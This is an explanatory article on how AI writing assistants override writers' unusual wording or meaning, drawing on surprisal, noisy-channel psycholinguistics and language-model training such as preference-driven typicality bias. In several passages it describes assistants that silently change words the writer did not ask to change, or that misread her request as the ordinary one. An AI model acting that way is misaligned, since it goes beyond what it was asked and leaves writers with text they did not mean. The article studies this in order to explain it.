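# How AI writing assistants should handle unusual intentions

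## What it means to override a writer

A writing assistant, or co-writer, is software that corrects, completes, suggests or rewrites a person's text. Examples include a phone's spelling corrector and a chatbot that drafts letters. Most current assistants rely on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow others. This makes them good at helping people say what people usually say. Problems arise when a writer has an unusual intention, which is a wording or meaning that she wants but the model treats as improbable. An assistant overrides her when it replaces or ignores what she meant in favour of something more probable.

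### Four kinds of help

Researchers sort writing assistants in several ways. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) cites a review of 115 studies that found systems differ in task, user, technology, interaction and surrounding ecosystem. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) distinguish assistants by whether the writer or the software takes the initiative, and whether the help concerns the text or the thinking behind it. More basic facts are useful for understanding overriding, namely what happens to the words on the page and what the writer has to do to refuse.

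Autocorrection changes words that the writer has already typed. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* describes a feature, on by default, that checks each word against a keyboard dictionary and replaces misspelled ones without the writer's confirmation. Since iOS 17, the phone has briefly underlined each replacement, so a writer who notices the change can tap the word to see other options and reject the replacement after the fact.

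Word and phrase suggestions appear beside the text, usually in a strip above a phone's keyboard. *STAR* (2025), a paper on typing in augmented reality, distinguishes suggestions that complete a word the writer has begun from those that correct a word she has typed in full. The text doesn't change until she taps one.

Inline completion shows its suggestion in the line itself, ahead of the cursor. In Gmail, users accept it by pressing Tab, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, and the feature is on by default. On an iPhone, the prediction appears in grey, and users accept it by pressing the space bar or reject it by continuing to type, according to AppleVis. People press the space bar after every word anyway, so accepting a prediction that way can be less deliberate than pressing Tab.

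Some AI tools rewrite text when the writer asks them to. Google's "Help me write" tool in Gmail drafts an email from an instruction, or reworks an existing draft through options such as "Formalize" and "Shorten". Apple's similar tool, Write with Siri, drafts from a description or comments on what the person has written. A writer who requests a rewrite has rarely asked for each change in it, and to refuse one substitution she must first find it in a paragraph where every word may be new.

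### Next-word probability, prior and surprisal

A single mechanism can produce all four kinds of help. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given "so long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and computes new probabilities for the next word. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" is 0.77. When the program rewrites a draft, it starts from the instruction and the old draft and generates the new one in the same way, as a series of probable continuations. Later training on instructions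 and human preferences changes which continuations are probable.

Suppose a writer types "the grief was punctual", meaning that it arrived at six each evening, when her husband used to come home. After "the grief was", a model might give "palpable" a probability of 0.02 and "punctual" a probability of 0.00001, making "palpable" 2,000 times as probable. These figures are invented, but a gap of this kind is realistic.

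Both numbers are priors. A prior is how likely the assistant considers a wording or meaning before it weighs what this writer typed. Spelling correctors have long used priors. *LipSpell* (2026) describes a 1991 method by Church and Gale that scores each candidate word by multiplying its prior, estimated from its frequency in a large collection of text, by the chance that someone who meant that word would have typed the letters on the screen. The keyboard in *STAR* does much the same for touch, multiplying a word's probability by the probability that the user was aiming at its letters. Such evidence can outweigh a low prior. For example, "punctual" and "palpable" share a first letter and a length but little else, so someone aiming for one would rarely type the other.

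Surprisal expresses the same probabilities on a more convenient scale. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) credits the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

s(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, in bits. Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. "Palpable" has a surprisal of about 5.6 bits and "punctual" about 16.6. The difference of 11 bits is the same factor of 2,000, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Surprisal doesn't measure whether a word is good or whether the writer meant it.

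### Changed text, misread requests and steering

Suppose a writer asks an assistant to fix the punctuation in her paragraph, and the assistant returns it with the phrase "the grief was palpable", which she didn't write. She could see the change by comparing the two versions, but she may not think to do that when she only asked for punctuation fixes.

An assistant can also override her without changing any of her words. Suppose she asks it to continue from "the grief was punctual", and it writes about a sorrow so heavy that it filled the house. The assistant has misread her instruction as a request for the usual paragraph about grief, and has dropped her idea that grief keeps to a schedule. It could have asked what she meant, but Jurafsky and Martin note that current models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so make wrong assumptions about what people want. Comparing drafts would not reveal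 this failure, because the assistant deleted nothing.

Steering happens before the writer has typed the word she intends. Suppose she has typed "the grief was" and is about to type "punctual" when the assistant suggests "palpable" in grey ahead of the cursor, and she accepts it. The suggestion has changed her choice of word, though the assistant hasn't replaced or misread anything she wrote. A record of her keystrokes would look the same if the assistant had correctly guessed the word she intended.

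Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Interpretive Proactivity*, make a similar distinction between systems that offer new content and systems, such as autocorrect, that interpret a person's input and commit to that reading. A wrong commitment stays in the document until the writer notices it, deletes it and retypes, sometimes against the same correction a second time. On their account, a wrong suggestion requires little more than a glance because it never enters the text.

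They are right about how much work repair takes. But the estimate for suggestions assumes the writer already knows what she wants and rejects everything else. Kenneth Arnold, a computer scientist who studied predictive text, says in Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* that suggestions "are taken as suggestions of what to write", and criticizes the usual evaluations for treating people "like transcribing machines". If Arnold is right, the writer accepts some wrong suggestions and never repairs them because she does not see them as errors.

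### Slips, mistakes and intentions still forming

An assistant that never questioned an improbable word would correct poorly, because many improbable words are slips. A slip is a typed form that the writer did not intend, such as a typo or a dropped word. This definition follows *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), which defines a slip as any action that was not what the person intended. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) distinguishes slips, in which the action departs from the plan, from mistakes, in which the person does what she planned but the plan was wrong.

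Suppose a writer types that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988. It fell in 1989, but the text alone doesn't show why she wrote 1988. If she knows the right year and hit the wrong key, she made a slip, and correcting it restores what she meant. If she believes the Wall fell in 1988, she typed what she meant but made a factual mistake. An assistant that silently fixes the year then puts a true claim into her text that she does not hold. If she is writing a novel in which the Wall falls a year early, 1988 is an unusual intention, and correcting it overrides her.

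Probability alone cannot sort such cases. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on both how likely the message is and whether the person put it into words without error. The paper compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A good model may still give the Cordelia sentence a lower probability, since people write about some "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A low probability can therefore come from an unusual message or from an error in wording it.

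Slips can also look ordinary. In one of Reason's examples, a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip but not a strange phrase. Norman describes "capture errors", in which a familiar routine replaces the intended one, as when a driver who means to go to the fish shop follows the usual route home instead. A writer who intends "punctual" could likewise type "palpable" out of habit. The slip would then be the probable word, and an assistant that looks for errors among improbable words would miss it.

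Norman's analysis starts with "intentions as given", but writers often do not have settled intentions. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, argues that people work out what they want to say partly by trying to say it, and that a good answer from a model can end the attempt too soon. In Wang's central case, an author has written that a proposed mechanism explains why some outcome recurred, when her evidence shows only that it did recur. To repair the sentence, she goes back to her notes, which group several reports that do not quite match under one heading. She has to work out how the reports belong together before she can say what the mechanism would explain. Before she does, a model supplies a sentence that keeps the observation and drops the causal claim. The sentence is accurate, she understands it fully, and it works in the passage, so she moves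 on and never forms the explanation she might have found in the reports.

The case is constructed, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Wang accepts that a teacher could have supplied the same sentence, though a model is available at every difficulty and a teacher is not. The abandoned line of thought might also have led only to the discovery that the reports concern different things, which Wang would count as an achievement too. The argument does not cover a writer who already understands a connection and lacks only the words for it, since help with the words lets her express what she understands.

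Fidelity, the match between a text and what the writer meant, is hard to define when the writer's intention is still unformed. Suppose a writer is stuck after "the grief was", with a vague sense that the description should involve a clock, and she accepts the assistant's suggestion of "palpable". Judged by what she could have stated at that moment, the assistant served her well, because she wanted an adjective that goes with grief. She may be just as satisfied the next day, but by then the suggestion has helped to shape her opinion. The remaining standard is the sentence she would have written on her own, but nobody can observe it, and it might have used "punctual" or been something she would have deleted. Anyone who measures fidelity has to choose among these standards, and the choice can determine the result.

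### Why being right on average is not enough

If the model's figures for the grief sentence are exactly right, then of 100,000 people who write "the grief was", 2,000 continue with "palpable" and one continues with "punctual". An assistant that assumed nobody ever means "punctual" would look very accurate, because it would be wrong about only one person in 100,000, but it would be wrong every time someone did mean "punctual".

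*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) finds the same arithmetic in software that identifies which language a text is in. When a language makes up less than a thousandth of the texts, its prior is so low that the software labels a text English even if it fits the rare language a hundred times better. Misidentifying every text in the rare language barely lowers the overall accuracy.

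Perplexity, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes as a standard measure of a language model's quality, is closely related to average surprisal. It also barely reflects how a model handles one unlikely word. If a thousand-word essay contained "punctual" once, and a model improved so much that it assigned "punctual" the same probability as "palpable", the average surprisal would fall by only about 0.011 bits per word.

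An assistant needs a prior about what people usually write, because without one it could not correct "teh" to "the". But a new thought usually combines words that rarely appear together, such as "grief" and "punctual", even when each word is common. An assistant that relies on its prior will therefore handle the routine parts of an essay well and make mistakes in the sentences that were the writer's reason for writing it.

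Personal settings only partly help. Google tailors Smart Compose to "the way you normally write", which should suit a poet who has described emotions in terms of clocks for years. It helps less when someone does this for the first time, because their past emails also make "punctual" an unlikely word for an emotion.

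## How a reader infers what a writer meant

An assistant has two kinds of evidence about what a writer meant: its prior expectations and the text she typed. Psychologists who study how people understand imperfect language combine the two with a rule they call the noisy-channel model. The name comes from engineering, where a channel carries a message and noise is anything that alters it on the way. In language, noise includes slips by the writer and misreadings by the reader. In his lecture slides *Language processing over a noisy channel*, the psycholinguist Edward Gibson gives a newspaper example in which "thirty sows and pigs" in a river became "thirty thousand pigs".

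The rule is:

P(meaning | text) ∝ P(meaning) × P(text | meaning)

The left side is the probability that the writer meant something, given the text. The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the probability that a writer with that meaning would have produced exactly this text, either by typing accurately or by making a slip. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so a reader can compare two candidate meanings by multiplying the two factors for each and seeing which product is larger. Church and Gale's 1991 spelling corrector applied the same rule to single words.

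### Two worked cases

The table applies the rule to two typed phrases, "the grief was punctual" and "a letter form my brother". All the figures are invented.

| Typed word | Possible intended word | Prior | Chance of typing the word on the screen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| punctual | punctual | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.0000098 |
| punctual | palpable | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 |
| form | form | 0.000001 | 0.98 | 0.00000098 |
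| form | from | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

In the first case, "palpable" has 2,000 times the prior probability of "punctual". But someone who means "palpable" types "punctual" only once in a million attempts, while someone who means "punctual" nearly always types it. The odds are therefore about 490 to 1 in favour of keeping the word. In the second case, people who mean "from" type "form" twice in a thousand attempts, because swapping two neighbouring letters is an easy mistake. The odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of correcting the word.

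A strong prior alone is therefore not enough reason to override the typed word. The prior is heavily against the typed word in both cases, but the answers differ because one slip is common and the other is extremely rare. If people typed "form" for "from" only once in a million attempts, "form" would be the more likely intention by about 20 to 1, even with a prior of 50,000 to 1 against it. "Palpable" would be more likely than "punctual" if people typed "punctual" for it more than about once in 2,000 attempts. A working assistant would also have to consider other candidates, such as "mutual", which shares more letters with "punctual".

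The rule also counts against continuing "the grief was punctual" with the usual paragraph about heavy sorrow. A person who wanted that paragraph would be unlikely to write "punctual", so the second factor counts strongly against that reading.

The rule offers little help when a writer who means "punctual" types "palpable" out of habit. Even if half the people who meant "punctual" typed "palpable", the odds would be almost 4,000 to 1 that an assistant that saw "palpable" would be right to leave it.

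### The mother, the candle and the daughter

*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) is the best-known test of whether people reason this way. One of its test sentences was "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Taken literally, this means the candle receives the daughter, but if the writer left out "to" before "the daughter", the daughter receives the candle, which is a far more likely event.

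After each sentence, participants answered a yes-or-no question, which in this example was whether the daughter received something or someone. Readers who answered "yes" had restored the missing word, while those who answered "no" had taken the sentence literally. In the basic version, each person read 20 test sentences, half of them implausible, mixed in with 60 ordinary ones. The test sentences came from five pairs of constructions, so the researchers could vary how many words a reader had to add or remove to make sense of a sentence.

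Readers were much more willing to repair an implausible sentence when the repair was small. Gibson reports that they took such sentences literally 93.4% of the time when the repair needed two changes, as in "The ball kicked the girl" (for "The ball was kicked by the girl"), and 56.1% of the time when it needed one. They were also readier to suspect a missing word than an extra one, reading the sentence literally 46.0% of the time in the first case and 66.1% in the second. MIT's *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* gives an example: most people assume that "The businessman benefitted the tax law" lacks a "from", but fewer suspect an extra word in "The tax law benefitted from the businessman". This fits the model, because a sentence has only a few words that could be dropped, while an accidental extra word could be almost any word in the language, so any particular insertion is improbable.

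The researchers then changed the surrounding sentences. When they put errors into 30 of the 60 ordinary sentences, readers suspected more errors elsewhere, and literal readings of the one-change sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. In another version, they left the ordinary sentences clean but raised the share of implausible ones from 2 in 16 to 5 in 16. Literal readings rose from 56.1% to 72.6%, because readers who had met many odd meanings were less likely to treat another as a mistake.

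This last result matters most for unusual intentions because it shows that people don't apply a fixed prior to everything they read. But the version with more odd sentences was also longer and had different participants, so fatigue or different strategies might have explained the change. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both problems and again found that readers who met more implausible sentences took them more literally. An assistant that read the same way would be slower to correct a poet's tenth strange phrase than her first, if it had reason to think she meant the first nine.

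It is less certain that the participants were inferring what a writer meant. Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference*, points out that they had no writer to communicate with, since the sentences appeared one at a time in a survey. Fang suspects that many participants misread the sentences. People often overlook a doubled "the" or two swapped words, and a participant who didn't notice the missing "to" made no judgement about the writer.

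Fang also describes a later experiment that conflicts with the assumed pattern of errors. In 2018, Rachel Ryskin and colleagues told readers that they were seeing transcripts of someone's speech, and asked them to retype each sentence and fix anything the speaker hadn't intended. Readers swapped words much more often than they added or removed one. For example, they were more likely to swap "candle" and "daughter" than to add "to". The 2013 analysis had treated additions and deletions as the only repairs readers consider.

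*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) describes non-literal readings as firmly established and their source as controversial. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) avoid part of the dispute by treating the rule as a description of the results people reach, whatever mental process produces them. They studied sentences such as "More students have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but compares nothing. They used language models to estimate the prior probability of each possible intended sentence, and human judgements to help estimate the chances of error. The resulting probabilities helped to predict how acceptable 494 people found different versions of the sentence. That supports the rule as a description, but it doesn't make every repair a good decision. If Fang is right about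 misreading, some of the 2013 repairs were oversights that nobody should copy.

### When an odd remark changes the background

Readers in the 2013 experiment adjusted over dozens of sentences, but a single remark can be enough to make someone adjust. In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) consider someone who throws fifteen marbles into water and reports, "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles almost always sink, and "some" is strictly true even if all fifteen did, so a listener with a strong prior should conclude that they all sank. Yet most people conclude that a few floated, and they start to wonder whether the marbles are ordinary.

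The researchers compared people's answers with a standard model from pragmatics, the study of how people infer intended meaning from literal words. In this model, called Rational Speech Acts, a listener imagines a speaker who picks the most informative true statement available. A speaker who saw every marble sink would tend to say "all", so "some" suggests that not all of them sank. The listener then multiplies the chance that the speaker would choose "some" in each situation by the prior probability of that situation. When the prior is extreme, it outweighs the evidence from the word "some".

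Suppose a listener starts out 95% sure that all fifteen marbles sank, and puts the other 5% on outcomes in which one to fourteen did. In the standard model, if the speaker's preference for informative statements has the strength that best fitted the researchers' data, hearing "some" lowers the listener's confidence that all fifteen sank only to 90%.

In the experiment, sixty participants first estimated how many objects would sink, break, stick to a wall and so on in 90 scenarios, which gave the researchers a prior for each scenario. Two groups of 120 then read the same scenarios with a witness's remark. When the remark used "some", their estimates rose only slightly with the prior, far less than the standard model predicted. When the remark did not bear on the number, such as "What a stupid thing to do", their answers followed the prior closely, which shows that they hadn't forgotten their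 world knowledge.

Degen and colleagues therefore made the listener unsure whether the usual prior applies at all. In their revised model, the world may be "wonky", in which case the listener treats every number of sunken marbles as equally likely before she hears the remark. She then infers from the remark both how many sank and whether the world is wonky. With the invented prior above and an even chance of wonkiness, hearing "some" now leaves her only about 33% sure that all the marbles sank, and about 64% sure that the world is wonky. "Some" would be a poor way to describe normal marbles, so hearing it is evidence that these marbles aren't normal.

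The revision reduced the model's mean squared error in predicting the number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15. The researchers chose the settings that best fitted those same answers, so the lower error somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. But with the same settings, the model also predicted the pattern in a further test, in which 60 other people judged whether the objects were normal. People suspected abnormal objects when "some" described an event that was either very unlikely or almost certain.

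A spelling corrector with a fixed prior works like the standard model. It weighs each strange word against ordinary usage, regardless of the strange words that came before. But someone reading a novel in which the Berlin Wall falls in 1988 may conclude after one or two such details that the book has its own history, and stop treating them as errors. Degen and colleagues leave open whether listeners revise their view of the objects, the event, the speaker's beliefs or the speaker's way of using words. Their assumption that a surprised listener finds every outcome equally likely is also crude, since a reader who accepts "punctual" as a description of grief does not then expect all adjectives equally.

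### Why people bother to say things

Most facts go unmentioned because nobody needs to hear them, so what people say is a skewed sample of what is true. Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022), in *This better be interesting*, cite earlier research in which people retelling stories about stabbings tended to mention the weapon when it was an ice pick but not when it was a knife. To use invented figures, if 99 stabbings in 100 involved a knife and the other an ice pick, and speakers mentioned knives 5% of the time and ice picks 90% of the time, ice picks would account for 1% of the stabbings but about 15% of the weapons mentioned.

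Rohde and colleagues tested whether readers expect a fact to be more unusual when someone chooses to announce it. Participants completed a sentence about, for example, how many T-shirts a man called Liam owns, choosing between a number close to people's average guess (21) and a higher one (29). When the sentence reported what a neighbour *thinks*, participants tended to choose the lower number. When the neighbour *announced* it, they split about evenly. A second experiment found the same difference between a neighbour who answers a question and one who brings up T-shirts unprompted. Addressing a crowd instead of one person had a small effect in a third experiment, but a fourth, with 275 participants, found no reliable difference between announcing something and announcing it to a crowd.

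The effects were small. Across the experiments, participants chose the higher number between 42% and 55% of the time. The researchers note that the two numbers were fairly close together and that a narrator stood between the reader and the neighbour. They also can't rule out that participants relied on which words usually appear together, without thinking about the neighbour's reasons for speaking.

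If the effect is real, a reader should consider both how likely someone is to have a thought and how likely she is to write it down once she has it. A language model's prior already reflects some of this, because the model learns from what people chose to write. For example, ice picks appear as weapons more often in its training text than crime figures would suggest. But its prior averages over many kinds of writing, including routine messages from people who had nothing new to say. Someone who begins a paragraph of an essay unprompted is more likely to have something unusual in mind than someone filling in a form, and an assistant that treats the two alike will underestimate how likely the essay writer is to mean something unusual.

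### A model of the particular writer

Readers also interpret the same words differently depending on who produced them. In three experiments in 2017, Gibson and other colleagues played implausible sentences to native English speakers, some in a native accent and some in a foreign one. Listeners were more likely to hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter" as a sentence with a missing "to" when the speaker had a foreign accent. The researchers attribute this to listeners expecting more errors in foreign-accented speech.

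Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, build such beliefs into the noisy-channel rule. In their account, a listener holds a model of her conversational partner with three parameters. Identity covers attributes such as age, gender and dialect, and sets what the partner typically means and how she typically says it. A British speaker's "bonnet" is more likely to be part of a car, and an American's a hat. Fidelity (Φ) is how reliably the partner's words match her meaning. Knowledge (Λ) is how closely her messages keep to what a well-informed person of that identity would mean. In simplified form, the two factors of the rule become:

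P(text | meaning) = Φ × (usual wording for this meaning) + (1 − Φ) × (any wording at all)

P(meaning) = Λ × (typical meanings for this partner) + (1 − Λ) × (any meaning at all)

When fidelity is high, the words heard are strong evidence of what the speaker meant. In Wu and Cai's illustration, an utterance favours the literal meaning over a close neighbour by about 70 to 1 when fidelity is 0.92, but by only about 4 to 1 when it is 0.18. If the listener's prior favours the neighbour by 10 to 1 (an invented figure), she accepts the literal meaning at the higher fidelity and replaces it at the lower. This explains why people discount the literal words of a speaker they consider less competent. Their expectations outweigh her words because the words are weaker evidence, not because they think her ideas are more ordinary.

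The same change would reverse the "punctual" case. If an assistant thought the writer so unreliable that she might type "punctual" for "palpable" once in a thousand attempts, the same sentence and prior would give odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of correcting the word, instead of 490 to 1 in favor of keeping it.

Discounting a speaker's words can lead listeners to miss a meaning that was clearly expressed. Wu and Cai describe a 2015 experiment by Shiri Lev-Ari in which listeners clicked on pictures as a speaker named them. After naming a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, the speaker told them to click the ferry, which sounds the same as "fairy" in the local dialect. The display showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners chose the mermaid more often when the speaker was a non-native who had made mistakes while explaining the task. They followed the theme of imaginary creatures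 even though the word exactly matched one of the pictures.

The speaker's knowledge affects the other factor. In Wu and Cai's example, a medically nonsensical remark surprises a listener more when it comes from an experienced physician than from a first-year student. Knowledge also helps a reader tell a slip from a mistaken belief. A historian who types that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988 has probably hit the wrong key, whereas a schoolchild may believe it. This is awkward for experts with new ideas, because the better informed a listener thinks they are, the more firmly she expects them to say what well-informed people say.

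The model organizes existing findings, and its numerical illustrations use assumed values. One of its untested predictions is that listeners who hear a non-native speaker produce many well-formed sentences should come to treat her errors as they would a native speaker's. Its single fidelity score is also a weakness for assistants, because it lumps all kinds of error together, although listeners can tell them apart. Ryskin's readers, for example, suspected swapped words more often after seeing that a source tended to swap them. If an assistant took a writer's habit of typing "form" for "from" as a sign of general unreliability, rather than a tendency to transpose letters, it would start doubting her adjectives as well.

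### From listeners to assistants

Most of these experiments show what people conclude, but few can show whether the conclusion was right. Gibson's participants read invented sentences, so there was no real writer's meaning to check their answers against. In Lev-Ari's experiment the correct answer was known, and the extra clicks on the mermaid were errors. Human readers are therefore a source of ideas for assistants, but a poor standard of accuracy. Language models also may not respond to implausible sentences as people do.

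The rule is better supported, since it follows from the laws of probability, but its answers are only as good as the numbers put into it. For the second factor, an assistant may have better evidence than a reader, who sees only the finished sentence. The assistant could consider the keyboard layout, how often this writer makes a given slip, and whether she typed "palpable", deleted it and replaced it with "punctual". The prior is harder to get right, for the reasons Degen and Rohde's experiments illustrate. Ordinary usage is a good first guess about a stranger's sentence, but it becomes less reliable as the writer shows signs of departing from it.

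A reader who supplies a missing "to" in her head leaves the sentence as it was and can change her mind, but an assistant that makes the same inference may change the text. Odds of 2 to 1 might be enough for a private guess, but whether they are enough for a correction depends on how much harm a wrong correction would do.

Readers also recheck words they may have misread. Fang describes a 2009 experiment by Roger Levy and colleagues with sentences such as "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee by the opposing team". When readers reached "tossed", their eyes often went back to "at", apparently to check whether it had been "as", which would have made "tossed" easier to understand. They did this less when the earlier word was "toward", which doesn't look like a word that would have helped in this way.

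Later words can settle the "punctual" case in the same way. The writer's next sentence might be "It came at six", which is much more likely to follow "punctual" than "palpable". If it were a hundred times more likely, the odds in favor of keeping "punctual" would rise from 490:1 to 49,000:1. An autocorrector that replaces a word as soon as she presses the space bar has to decide before she types that sentence.

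## Why language models fall back on the likely version

An assistant that followed the noisy-channel rule would weigh its prior against the words the writer typed. A language model doesn't do this as a separate step. The weight it gives its prior depends on choices about how developers train it and how the software picks words from its probabilities, and several of those choices favour the likely version.

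### Learning from everybody's next word

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in a very large collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the surprisal of the word that actually follows. Over many passages, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word really comes next.

Pretraining doesn't push rare words below their true frequency, but it rewards plausible continuations regardless of what a particular writer wants. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, note that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an instruction or work out which task the user has in mind.

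Language models can favor probable text even when a task has only one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The coded letters fully determine the answer, so how probable the message is should make no difference. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and only 13% when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 has since been replaced, and these figures don't show how often current models make such errors.

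### Picking a word from the probabilities

The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a step called decoding uses these probabilities to choose the text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable word. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, it would follow "so long and thanks for" with "all" every time, although the model gives other words a combined probability of 56%.

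Most chatbots instead draw a word at random, often after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises "all" from 44% to 58% and cuts "that" from 8% to 2%. Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps words in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, then discards the rest. With a threshold of 90%, "that" can never appear, because the three likelier words already total 92%. "Punctual" would also be discarded after "the grief was".

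Developers have good reason to exclude improbable words, because most of them are wrong. Raising the temperature makes "punctual" more likely after "the grief was", but it does the same for thousands of words that make no sense there. Temperature adjusts each word's chances using only its probability, so it can't separate a surprising word that someone might mean from a word that nobody would.

Decoding does less damage when the writer has already supplied the unusual word. If she pastes in "the grief was punctual" and asks for a punctuation check, a good model should give "punctual" a high probability at that point in the corrected version, because the word is in the draft. But if the model still gives "palpable" a slightly higher probability, greedy decoding will always choose "palpable".

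### Fine-tuning on model answers

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer requests, so developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that the people they worked with who write such examples followed an idealized format, with correct facts, readable paragraphs, bullet points for advice and comments in code. The examples rarely included a flawed question or a request for deliberate mistakes. The researchers argue that this causes "cognitive inertia", in which models learn the conventions so thoroughly that they keep to them when a user asks for something else.

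A separate experiment shows how much variety a model can lose after pretraining. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy continue the same poems many times, then scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after the next stage, training on human preferences.

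About 70% of the loss of variety therefore came before preference training began. Some of that loss may have been an improvement, since a pretrained model can score well on variety by producing text that doesn't fit the poem. The result still limits how much of the problem preference training, the next cause, can explain, at least for this family of models.

### Preference training and typicality bias

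In preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and developers use these comparisons to build a reward, a score that predicts which answers people will like. The developers then adjust the model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that the raters' choices contain a typicality bias, which is a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They point to psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. They represent the bias with an extra term in the reward for an answer y:

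r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version also has a noise term.) If α is positive, a more probable answer gets a higher reward than an equally good but less probable one.

Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximize

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

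KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The quantity to maximize is the average, over answers drawn from p, of r(y) − β log[p(y)/p_ref(y)]. This can be rewritten as −β times the average of log[p(y)/(p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. It is largest when p is proportional to the expression it is divided by:

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

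Substituting the biased reward turns the α term into another power of p_ref:

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1, and answers of equal merit keep the odds they had in the reference model. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which exaggerates the existing differences in their odds.

Suppose two phrasings are equally good, and the reference model produces the familiar one 90% of the time and the unfamiliar one 10%, odds of 9 to 1. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the odds become 9², or 81 to 1. The unfamiliar phrasing then appears about 1.2% of the time. The 2,000 to 1 odds for "palpable" over "punctual" would become 4 million to 1. A temperature of 0.5 also squares the odds, but this effect applies to whole answers and is built into the model, so it isn't visible among the settings.

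Under the formula, an unfamiliar phrasing appears as often as the familiar one only if its merit is higher by (α + β) × log 9, compared with β × log 9 without the bias. When α equals β, the required advantage is twice as large. A model can still learn to respect an unusual wish if raters know about the wish and reward it enough. But a rater who sees "punctual" beside "palpable" and doesn't know which one the writer meant has no reason to give "punctual" that advantage.

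To check that α is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

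There is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so only because it is familiar. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer or better organized one may also be more probable, so part of the measured bias may be real merit. An α of 0.57 is also not enough to calculate γ for any commercial model, because γ depends on β too, and because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

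Some narrowing also happens within a single answer. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measures it with a branching factor, roughly the number of realistic next words at each point. The factor falls as a model writes, both in pretrained models and in those with later training, though later training lowers it sharply from the start. When Yang replaced the model's own earlier words with random ones, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. An odd sentence from the writer might also briefly open up more options, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because random words are unlike a surprising sentence that makes sense.

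### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no new training. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask for five jokes with their probabilities. According to the abstract published by the machine-learning conference ICML, this request "relieves the pressure to produce a single 'typical' answer". A model that favours typical replies will repeat one particular joke when asked for a single joke, but will give different jokes when asked for several, because a typical list of jokes is varied.

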